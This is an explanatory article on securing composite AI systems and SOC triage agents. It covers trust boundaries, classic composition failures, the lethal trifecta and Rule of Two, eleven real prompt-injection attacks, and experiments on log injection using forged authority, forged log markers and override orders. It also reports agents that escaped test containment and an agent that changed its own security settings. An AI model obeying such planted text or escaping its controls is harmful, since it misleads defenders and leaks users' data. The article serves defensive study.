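# Security of composite AI systems and of AI agents used in cybersecurity

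## What composite AI systems are and how security teams use them

A composite AI system combines one or more language models with data, memory, tools and ordinary software. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up a customer's order, recall last week's conversation or delete a file. The surrounding software adds those abilities by fetching documents and pasting them into the model's input, keeping notes between sessions, and carrying out actions specified in the model's output. Examples include an office assistant that reads a user's email and books meetings, and a programming assistant that edits files and runs tests. Some researchers call these "compound AI systems".

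An attacker can compromise a composite AI system without starting from the model, for example by planting text in a web page that the system will later fetch, altering a record in its database, exploiting a bug in one of its software libraries, or stealing the password it runs under. The system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or take something out, and each added part tends to enlarge it. Cybersecurity tools are a difficult case because much of what they read is text that attackers wrote, such as logs of break-in attempts, suspicious emails, and malicious code.

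### The parts

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) traces a typical request through a composite system. A preprocessor rewrites the user's question into a fuller one. A retrieval module searches a database or the web and attaches what it finds. A model then splits the job into pieces and calls an application for each, such as a code interpreter or a calendar. Another model assembles the results into an answer, and a final model checks it before the user receives it.

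At each step, a model works only from its context, which is the text that the surrounding software gives it. Google's *Focus on Agents*, which maps the parts of such systems, divides this context into system instructions, the user's query, retrieved content and memory. System instructions are standing text in which the developer states the system's purpose and what it may do. Retrieved content is what the software has looked up for the current task, and memory is what it has kept from earlier sessions. The software combines these into a single prompt, often with special markers to separate them.

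A tool call is a model's request for other software to perform an action. For example, the model might output the name of a search function and a network address to search for. Ordinary software then runs the search and adds the result to the model's context. An agent is a model that repeats this process, choosing an action, having software carry it out and reading the result, until it reaches an answer or a time limit.

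Many systems connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *The Wild West of Agentic AI*. For example, if a company puts an MCP server in front of its ticket database, any assistant that supports MCP can query the tickets. The MCP specification classes tools as arbitrary code execution and requires the application to get the user's consent before running one. It also states that the protocol cannot enforce this requirement, so whether an assistant asks for consent depends on whoever built it.

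A guardrail is a filter or second model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. One common type reads a user's request and returns a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Because this type is itself a language model running on ordinary hardware, it is also part of the attack surface.

Orchestrating software connects these components. It controls what enters the context, which part runs next and what happens to the output. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* attributes most real-world failures to this "glue code" rather than to the model, but this is a judgement made without incident counts. The orchestrating software relies on programming libraries and databases, which in turn rely on processors, memory and network links. These layers have different owners. An earlier survey, *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), lists the hardware manufacturer, the cloud provider,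 the owner of the model, the owners of the training data, the developers of third-party software and the user whose data passes through. In an ordinary cloud deployment, none of them can inspect the whole system.

### One alert, from log line to decision

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's logs and respond to attacks. Its central software, the SIEM (security information and event management), collects logs and alerts in one place. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and the main job of the first tier of analysts is to identify them. Suppose a stranger on the internet probes a university's web server for a known weakness, and an AI assistant reads the resulting alert first.

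The server writes a line to its log, adding the time itself but copying much of the rest from the request, including the requested web address, the browser's description of itself, and perhaps a username typed into a login form. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) counts all of these among the fields an attacker controls. The attacker needs no account or internal access, because the server logs whatever it receives. The SIEM stores the line, one of its detection rules matches it, and an alert appears in the queue.

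Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe the Companion, an assistant they built inside the SOC of a large university to take over at this point. An analyst gives it a ticket number, and it runs a series of lookups, each depending on the last. A reputation service may show whether the outside address has a bad record. The SIEM shows which internal machine communicated with that address, and the university's network records link the machine's temporary address to a name and an owner. Every result goes into the model's context, next to the system instructions and the analyst's request. The model then drafts a report with a verdict, and the analyst closes or escalates the ticket. A more autonomous system might block the address or disconnect the machine by itself.

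A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The alert's path crosses five of them.

| Boundary | Who controls the text on the sending side | Who controls the receiving side |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to server log | The stranger, who writes the web address, browser description and attempted username | The server's operator, who sets the format and the timestamp |
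| Server log to SIEM | The operator for the format, still the stranger for the copied fields | The SOC, which writes the detection rules and alert titles |
| SIEM to model's context | The SOC and the stranger, mixed in one record | The developer and the analysts, who write the instructions and the request |
| Outside lookups to model's context | Reputation services and the owners of any web page found | The developer and the analysts, as above |
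| Model's output to analyst or tools | The model, under the influence of everything in its context | The SOC, which decides what a verdict can set in motion |

The stranger's words pass through every boundary and reach the model's context. By then they look like internal data, because they come from an internal database behind the university's logins.

Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in outside data. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. In the SOC, the sentence could sit in the username field of a failed login. Pandey and Bhujang measured how often such sentences change an assistant's output, and their results vary widely by wording and task. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)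 argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that detection filters, special training and markers around the data all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. It prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning one that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its authority.

If nobody can rule out the confusion, the deputy's permissions matter. Least privilege means giving each part only the permissions its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. The Companion follows the rule fairly strictly. It can call only a fixed set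 of functions, none of which can change anything in the SOC's systems, and the software checks the form of every request. The model runs on a machine inside the SOC, and Banstola and colleagues report that internal addresses and names stay on the university's network. Two risks remain. The model can run general web searches, which send text it chooses outside the network. A wrong verdict can also do harm without any write access if a tired analyst accepts it.

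### What security teams use these systems for

Alert triage, the sorting of alerts into those to close and those to investigate, has the most direct evidence of use. Six analysts at the university used the Companion on 108 live tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused all or part of the Companion's text in the final report on 98 tickets but kept its verdict on only 72. Most disagreements were over alerts that the Companion had called uncertain and the analysts closed as benign. More than half of those alerts came from network traffic typical of a tunnelling service, which is unremarkable on a campus where students run their own devices, but none of the Companion's tools contained that information.

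The analysts lowered the Companion's assessment on dozens of tickets and raised it on only two. The published counts imply that they left all 38 of its benign verdicts unchanged. Those verdicts may well have been correct, but Banstola and colleagues did not have anyone independently redo the tickets, so the study cannot show whether a real attack was missed, which is the error an attacker would want. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks (2026)*, an interview study of several SOCs, reports over-reliance on the model as a central concern.

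In the Companion's first four weeks, analysts ran only three tickets through it, because they would not sign their names to search results that a model had retyped. The researchers then had the tool software attach screenshots of the pages it consulted, which a text-only model could not have made up, and analysts ran the other 105 tickets after that. There was no control group, but the increase suggests that analysts drew their own trust boundary between the model and its tools. The researchers estimate that the heaviest users saved 30 to 50% of the time per ticket, compared with the analysts' own recollection of how long manual work took.

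*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises an older ten-month field study of 45 analysts and their 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common theme, at 31%, was understanding commands found in the evidence, followed by writing and editing text. The analysts used the model to help them interpret information and made the serious decisions themselves.

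For the other kinds of tool, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists possible uses of AI and gives invented scenarios, but it does not measure how many organisations use AI in these ways. In incident response, the work of containing an attack and repairing the damage, a system can combine alerts and forensic traces into one account of events, propose containment steps and run prepared response procedures in parallel. The directorate wants human approval for destructive or irreversible steps. In code review, a tool reads each change a developer submits. In the directorate's scenario, the tool flags user input that goes into a database unchecked, and the developers patch the code before release. Other tools also propose the patch, so they need permission to edit the code.

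Penetration testing is an authorised attack on one's own systems to find weaknesses before attackers do. In the directorate's scenario, a testing team gives a model the organisation's system architecture, account relationships and known vulnerabilities, and the model combines several minor flaws into a workable route to higher privileges. The model has "relatively broad permissions". This is in tension with the joint guidance of the same month, in which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data and to use them only for low-risk tasks. A map of every route into an organisation is extremely sensitive data. The same permissions seem to make a security agent both useful and potentially harmful.

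### Testing answers and testing effects

A test of a model's answers compares its output for a given input with a correct one. A test of a system's effects runs the whole system and checks what changed, such as which alerts it closed, which commands ran and what data left. The same output can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a model responds to a request by calling for the deletion of firewall logs, a test of answers only marks that text right or wrong. The call would delete the logs in a system whose agent can write to every file, but it would do nothing in the Companion, which has no function for deleting them.

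Two tests suggest that how well AI triages alerts can depend heavily on whether it is given the evidence or has to find it. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) covers 135 alerts, each with a selected recording of network traffic. GPT-5 recognised the false alarms almost perfectly and did well on the true ones. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave their agents only the alert and a connection to a live SIEM through MCP, so the agents had to decide what to look for. Across 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, five common ways of organising an agent missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attacks. The two tests used different data and models, so the difference in their results is weak evidence by itself that access to the evidence matters.

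The second test allows a cleaner comparison because the model and its access to evidence stayed the same. Tsegai and colleagues divided the work among four agents: one plans the investigation, one runs the searches, one challenges the proposed verdict and one judges. The share of missed attacks fell to 3.1%, while the share of alerts sent on to human analysts rose to 18.4%, from between 8.5% and 14.0%. The simpler designs did worse partly because they treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. In four of the five, when the agent's searches for surrounding activity found nothing, it dismissed at least 88% of the real attacks. A test that gives the model its evidence can't reveal this problem, because the model doesn't have to search.

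The 3.1% figure warrants some caution because all but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any benign alerts in the sample. By the paper's counts, a fixed instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The test also replayed recorded traffic from an ordinary simulated intrusion, in which the attacker had not written anything for a language model to read.

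## Why secure parts can form an insecure system

An AI assistant could leak its owner's files even if its developer had tested every part separately and found nothing wrong. Computer scientists encountered this problem decades before language models, in an accident with a compiler and in a mathematical result about connected machines. Both apply to agents, and language models add another difficulty.

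### The confused deputy

The NCSC's phrase "confusable deputy" goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which explains how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost billing records. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so it let the compiler write to any file in the system directory that held the statistics file. The billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

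Each part did its job. The compiler wrote its notes where the customer asked, and the operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare widened the compiler's permissions. The obvious patches don't work. The compiler can't refuse to write to every file in another directory, because customers have good reasons to write to some of them. Refusing the billing file by name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the list of refused files whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

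Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler acting under two authorities. It wrote the debugging notes on the customer's authority and the statistics on Tymshare's, but it couldn't tell the operating system which authority it was using. Engineers added a command for switching between them, then found that some programs needed more than two authorities and that some permissions had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the notes file, but a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of a program free of this weakness.

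### Secure machines that leak when connected

Hardy's compiler had too much permission. Daryl McCullough showed, in work that includes *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), that connecting two machines can create a leak even when neither has that fault. The setting was military computing, where people with and without clearance share a system. Noninterference requires that nothing cleared users do affects what uncleared users see. For machines that behave partly at random, one version requires whatever an uncleared user sees to be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

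A connection can break such a guarantee. For example, a device might add two secret inputs and a random key, then publish the result. It also sends the key to a secret output. Without the key, the published result reveals nothing about the inputs. But if someone wires the secret output to the second secret input, the device adds the key twice. In the binary arithmetic it uses, adding the same number twice cancels it, so the device publishes the first secret input unencrypted.

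McLean (1994) works through McCullough's own, subtler example in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*. A machine takes in secret requests and eventually sends a secret reply to each. An uncleared user can send it the word "cancel". If the machine has already replied to every request, it may respond with the notice "nothing to cancel", but it doesn't have to. The user learns nothing about the secret requests from the notice, because the machine might have received none or answered a thousand, and nothing from a missing notice, because the machine can always leave it out.

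Two of these machines can be connected so that each one's secret replies become the other's secret requests, and the "cancel" reaches both at once. A single secret request will then circulate between them forever, and at any instant one of them is still working on it. Once a secret request has entered, they can never both report "nothing to cancel", so an uncleared user who sees both notices learns that there has been no secret activity.

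McLean also estimates how much a malicious program on the secret side could leak this way. Suppose an idle machine sends the notice half the time. Both notices then appear together in a quarter of cases when there is no secret activity, and never when there is. By starting and stopping the requests, the program can signal to someone outside at about 0.17 bits per symbol. Each machine alone leaks nothing if it finishes its requests before anyone can observe that it is busy.

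McLean traces the problem to feedback. Several of the security properties he studied survive when one machine passes its output to the next in a line, but fail when the second machine's output returns to the first. In *The composability of non-interference* (1995), Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it with feedback. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes a stricter property, called restrictiveness, that any number of connected machines retain. Secure composition is therefore possible, but designers have to choose a property that allows it. This is still a practical issue, because the condition enforced by several working programming tools can fail when two programs that satisfy it run side by side, as Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional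 Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*.

An agent's loop involves feedback because each tool's result shapes the next call. Some agents also revise their plans in response to critiques, and Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, warn that a planted critique calling a plan too cautious could lead such an agent to drop a safety constraint. The theorems don't apply directly to agents, since they assume components with a proven property and a language model comes with no such proof. But they do imply that perfecting each part might not be enough. McLean's most robust property, separability, still holds under feedback, but it requires that uncleared activity never affect cleared activity. An equivalent rule for an email assistant would forbid it to do anything in a private mailbox in response to a stranger's message, even though handling such messages is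 most of its job.

### What a language model adds

Ordinary software has firm ways to stop data from acting as a program. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to run anything in it. A database can accept a command and a user's text separately, so that the text can't alter the command. A language model has no equivalent. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the software joins instructions and data into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Training can make the model less likely to obey instructions in the data, but can't guarantee that it will ignore them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this to building memory protection on a processor whose "do not run" mark works only some of the time.

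A model that ignored every instruction it found in data would be much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent summarising an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. It reads that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both. Text on a web page has changed the agent's task, probably in a way the user wants. The same thing happens whenever an agent learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by who wrote the text and how far it changes the task, but neither may be clear from the wording alone. Even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly, a stranger could still supply false facts, which can lead an agent to a harmful action without any instruction.

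The author of the data usually lacks the model's authority. A stranger can't open someone's mailbox but can send an email to an assistant that can. This is the same kind of accident Hardy described, but it is harder to prevent. Tymshare's programmers knew in advance which file was for statistics and which was for the customer, so they could have tied a capability to each purpose. A model decides at every step which tool to use and why, based on a context that mixes its owner's wishes with a stranger's. Capabilities would still limit what it can reach, but they wouldn't stop it from using a legitimate one on the stranger's behalf. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there, and advises them to check on whose behalf it acts.

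Defences, too, are hard to judge without knowing the system around them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) makes this point about privacy. Training a model not to recite its training data won't stop a search module from retrieving documents that the user has no right to see. Access rules on the search module won't protect a password that a developer has pasted into the system instructions, so a system with both defences can still leak even when each works as designed.

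### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison looks at what an agent can do rather than how well its model resists attack. An agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta and advises users to avoid it altogether. One MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, supplied all three. It let an agent read private code, read public issues that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes. Users who connect several tools through MCP can assemble the same combination by accident, and Willison warns that the vendors can't protect them from it.

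Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. The designer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, remove B by running it without real data, or restrict C by having a person approve each draft.

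Meta's rule covers more than Willison's because property C includes making changes as well as sending data out. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete firewall rules but cannot send anything out doesn't meet Willison's definition, because nobody can use it to steal data. It still has all three of Meta's properties and could do serious damage.

The Companion, the university's alert-triage assistant, reads text from attackers, looks up internal records, and runs web searches that can send text outside, so it has the full trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. Removing the web searches would satisfy both rules, because the Companion can't change anything in the SOC's systems. But an attacker could still try to make it call a real intrusion harmless. Meta places misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence" outcomes that its rule doesn't address. That may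 be reasonable for an email assistant, but not for one that triages alerts.

Both rules also depend on the designer classifying each part correctly. A designer could easily conclude that an agent reading only the SIEM lacks property A, forgetting that strangers wrote some of the text there. Outward channels are easy to overlook too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running a command that tests whether another machine responds. That command first looks up the other machine's name, and the lookup can carry data to an outside server.

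The Rule of Two applies to one agent in one session, so agents that each satisfy it can violate it when combined. Suppose one agent reads strangers' emails and a private calendar but can't send anything, which gives it properties A and B. It passes a summary to a second agent, which has private data and can send email. The second agent reads only internal messages, so its designer counts only B and C. But the summary can carry a stranger's instruction to the second agent, and together the two agents have all three properties. Stored memory can connect two sessions of a single agent in the same way, as an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature showed.

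Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, an agent may browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate. The web text is still in its context after the switch, so the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those internal systems.

### Eleven attacks and the case for a systems approach

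*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, just as an operating system assumes that any program it runs might be hostile. The software around the model must then enforce the security rules, whether a forbidden request comes from an attack, a mistake or a goal of the model's own. If that software blocks the request before it runs, the system stays secure even though the model failed.

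The paper applies five established security principles to eleven attacks on real products and tools. Besides least privilege, it uses tamper resistance, which means that an attacker cannot alter the parts that enforce security. Complete mediation means that every request passes through a check. Secure information flow means that sensitive data doesn't reach untrusted places, even indirectly. The last principle, the human weak link, requires a design to account for people who approve things they don't understand or set permissions badly.

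| Target or attack | What happened | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message with hidden instructions led the assistant to put private data into a link, which leaked it when the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed files | A web page led the programming agent to make its file system publicly accessible | Least privilege, information flow |
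| ChatGPT memory | Outside text planted a lasting instruction that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | Injected text led the programming agent to change its own security settings, which let it run unauthorised commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | A file led the chatbot to output a script, which ran in the user's browser and stole the login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
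| Terminal DiLLMa | Injected text led command-line tools to output control codes, which the user's terminal carried out | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | A web page led the browsing agent to copy personal details from a site where the user was logged in | Information flow, human weak link |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Injected text led the agent to send out secrets through its ordinary tools | Least privilege, information flow |
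| Cursor | A work ticket led the code editor to leak credentials from a developer's machine | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | Text in a code file led the agent to leak keys through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led an agent operating a computer to run a harmful command | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

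All eleven violate secure information flow and six violate least privilege, but these counts are rough. The paper's descriptions of the cases also list a violation of least privilege in the ChatGPT memory case, and violations of complete mediation and tamper resistance in the Cursor case. Ten of the eleven come from one researcher's blog, so the table can't show how common each failure is. It does show that attackers didn't need access to any model's internals. The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had switched off human approval for the relevant tool, or for nearly everything.

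The attacks in the table can also be used to test the two simpler rules, Willison's trifecta and the Rule of Two. Seven of the attacks are thefts that fit the trifecta: Copilot, both Devin cases, ChatGPT memory, Operator, Cursor and Claude Code. The Amp and ClickFix attacks gave the attacker control of a machine, with or without theft, so the Rule of Two describes them better. The other two, DeepSeek and Terminal DiLLMa, did their damage in the software that displayed the model's output. A designer who listed only the DeepSeek chatbot's tools could have missed the outward channel, because the user's browser ran the script. Either rule would flag these two systems only if the designer counted the display software as part of the agent.

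### How much a second layer of defence adds

A common alternative is to put a filter in front of a model that its developer has trained to resist injection. Suppose that, in separate tests, the filter misses 5% of attacks and the model obeys 10%. An attack on the combined system succeeds only if the filter misses it and the model then obeys it:

P(success) = P(filter misses) × P(model obeys, given that the filter missed)

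The separate tests don't measure how often the model obeys attacks that the filter misses. If the two kinds of failure are independent, that rate is 10%, and 0.5% of all attacks succeed. But the attacks that get past the filter may also work on the model. If all of them do, 5% of all attacks succeed, and the model's training adds no protection beyond the filter's.

The difference grows when an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

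| Share of missed attacks that the model obeys | Success per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a better-than-even chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% (independent failures) | 0.5% | 9.5% | 139 |
| 50% (partial overlap) | 2.5% | 40% | 28 |
| 100% (full overlap) | 5% | 64% | 14 |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same failed text again may achieve nothing if the filter always gives the same answer, but an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the table suggests. There is also reason to expect some overlap, because the filter and the model are often both language models and an attacker can search for wording that gets past both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers optimised an attack on each component separately, then combined the results to get past both.

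Withholding a permission can rule out an attack that a filter would only make less likely. An attacker can still search for the 1% of attacks that get past a filter that catches 99%. But if an agent has no tool for sending data outside the system, and no overlooked channel for doing so, the attacker can't steal data by that route, however the request is worded.

### Would more robust models be enough?

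Some developers may reasonably prefer to improve the model rather than add controls around it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences in the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that external controls take engineering time and make the system slower and less useful. Developers are also acting on their confidence in automated judgement. Willison reports, in his list of posts on the trifecta, that Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. In this mode, a model assesses the agent's actions alongside permission rules. If models became robust enough, repeated attempts would matter much less. If each independent attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, a thousand attempts would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing any success.

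The paper replies that a success rate measured on known attacks doesn't predict what a persistent attacker will achieve. Attackers repeatedly defeated the defences built into image-recognition models, and the paper finds that the same happens with language models, without attackers needing much more effort. It also argues that natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so even a model that resists manipulation may misjudge what its user has authorised. These are good arguments against relying on the model alone, but not against making it robust, and the paper supports combining robustness with controls outside the model.

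The harder question for the systems approach is who writes the rules. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745. A strict policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which needs different permissions, and by now the agent's context contains text that strangers may have written. Clearing the context would be safe but would lose the earlier work. Asking a language model to write the new policy would make security depend on a model's judgement again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as unsolved, because nobody can fully check a formal rule against an ambiguous sentence. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends partly on the task, since a fixed policy is much easier to write for a triage assistant with a few lookups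 than for an agent that might do anything its user asks.

Another objection is that sufficiently capable models will escape any containment, a concern that grew after OpenAI's agents escaped their test restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper replies that the containment was incomplete because a shared service gave the agents a way around the network restrictions. That is a fair reading of the incident, but defenders of containment could say the same after any breach, so their position is hard to refute. The paper's argument about tightening rules is more convincing. If the enforcement software works correctly and nothing else changes, removing a permission can't allow an action that the old policy blocked, whereas retraining a model to resist one attack might make it more vulnerable to others.

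## Misleading AI analysts through logs and alerts

Removing an AI analyst's dangerous permissions doesn't prevent it from calling a real intrusion harmless, because its job requires reading text the attacker wrote.

### Why logs are an unusual input

An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to hope that an assistant will visit it, whereas a server logs the attacker's requests by design. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a single request can carry both the intrusion attempt and the text meant to excuse it. The defender can't simply discard the attacker's text, because it is often the evidence. For example, if someone tries to break into a database through a web form, what they typed into the form is the proof.

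Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) explain in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that cloud logs have the same weakness. When someone requests a file from cloud storage, the provider establishes some facts itself, such as the credential used and the address the request came from, but copies others word for word from the request, including the file name. They built a decoy storage area that no legitimate user has any reason to touch, and an agent that investigates whoever touches it. The decoy makes alerts more reliable, since any visitor is suspect. It also gives attackers more opportunity for injection, because an intruder who can upload files can name them anything and expect a defender to read the names.

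### From request to verdict

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* shows the attack in its simplest form. A consultant at the security company put an instruction in the browser description of a web request, then gave the resulting log line to a model set up to summarise logs for a SOC. The summary gave a false source address. The same approach worked on a second model when the instruction was in the username of a failed remote login. On a third model, the consultant used a failed Windows login to make the summary name a payroll workstation as the source, which would send investigators to the wrong machine. The log stayed accurate each time, so an analyst who opened it would have seen the real address. These are single outputs from unnamed models and don't show how often the attack works.

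Length limits on log fields can offer less protection than documentation suggests. The consultant found documentation that limited Windows usernames to 20 characters, but the log of a failed login kept 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain name. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, Microsoft decided that this did not need immediate servicing. The report to Microsoft was about the log fields, not one of its AI assistants.

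At least one commercial assistant had a flaw of this kind. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes how an attacker could send a request containing hidden instructions to a Google Cloud customer and wait for the customer to ask the assistant about its logs. The assistant might then show a convincing phishing link or misuse other services connected to it. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (named for three Gemini flaws, not Willison's rule) notes that this attack needs almost no social engineering. Tenable rated the flaw as medium severity, and SecurityWeek reported that Google had patched it.

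Injected text can only work if it reaches the model. Many assistants search the logs for entries that match the analyst's question and pass only those to the model. *The blind sentinel*, by emergingevaluationsproject, shows the effect of this step in 2,250 test runs with five small open models and a planted instruction to refer the analyst to the attacker's email address. With ten logs, one of them poisoned, 60.4% of summaries followed the instruction. With 100 logs, one of them poisoned, none did, but only because the search never retrieved the poisoned entry. With 50 logs, the search retrieved it every time, and still no summary followed the instruction.

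The overall success rate of 16.1% is therefore a poor guide to the risk at any particular SOC. Worryingly, the attack worked best under the conditions good analysts create when they narrow a search to a few suspicious entries. Repeating the poisoned entry didn't help the attacker, and among ten logs it cut the success rate to 13.6%, perhaps because the models then treated the text as noise.

### The Watchtower experiment

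Pandey and Bhujang ran the most detailed published comparison of attacks and defences. They used a single model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and generated artificial logs of malicious activity such as database attacks, password guessing and suspicious scanning. To each malicious log they added one piece of injected text, in a randomly chosen field that an attacker could have written. They tried four kinds of text:

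- **Direct override:** an order to disregard earlier instructions.
- **Forged authority:** a claim that someone senior, such as a SOC administrator, has approved the entry.
- **Forged structure:** an imitation of the marker that ends a log, followed by a verdict that seems to come from the system itself.
- **Obfuscated text:** an instruction dressed up to look like encoded data.

The model had to label the log, summarise it or recommend a response, under one of four set-ups. The undefended version pasted the log straight into the prompt. The structured version put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The sanitised version added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The constrained version kept the tags but not the filter, and limited the model's output to a short menu of labels or prewritten sentences. Four attacks, three tasks and four set-ups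 make 48 conditions, each with 200 logs, of which 120 were malicious.

An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious log benign or advised against acting on it. For summaries, an attack succeeded if the summary followed the injected instruction, left out the logged attack or ended with a false benign judgement. Obfuscated text never worked, and direct overrides never changed a label, though they affected up to 15% of summaries. The other two types of attack succeeded much more often.

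| Task | Attack | Undefended | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Label | Forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response | Forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

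The failed attacks serve as a rough control. The model never misjudged a malicious log that carried obfuscated text, so the successes in the table probably come from the injected words rather than from ordinary mistakes. The main figures each have a margin of error of about seven to nine percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little.

Across all 48 conditions, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with structure, 13.2% with sanitising and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because half of the conditions used attacks that hardly ever worked. For the two effective attacks, the average fell from about 50% to 22.5% with sanitising and 23.5% with constrained output. Constrained output ranks first overall only because it stopped nearly all the direct overrides, which a competent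 attacker would not use. The results cover only malicious logs, so they don't show whether a defence raised more false alarms.

### Why the results varied

Summaries were the most vulnerable because they leave the model more to decide. A label is one choice among a few, but a summary requires the model to judge which evidence matters, what to leave out and how strongly to word the conclusion, and forged text can influence any of these decisions. Success was also defined more broadly for summaries, since a softened description counted. This might explain part of the gap between 17% and 96%, but far from all of it, because Pandey and Bhujang found that the model lowered a label's severity without calling the log benign in less than 8% of cases in every labelling condition.

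The researchers counted almost no misleading summaries with an explicit benign label. If that count is right, a monitoring tool that searched for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of them. But the count may be too low, because the one example printed in the paper says that the log "has been classified as benign".

Forged authority succeeded 15% of the time with structured input alone and 33% once the researchers also constrained the model's output to a menu of labels. The menu takes effect after the model has read the forged claim, so it can prevent strange output but not the choice of a wrong label. This explains why the menu might not help, but not why the success rate doubled. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a narrower choice makes the model more likely to defer to the forged authority, but they did not test this.

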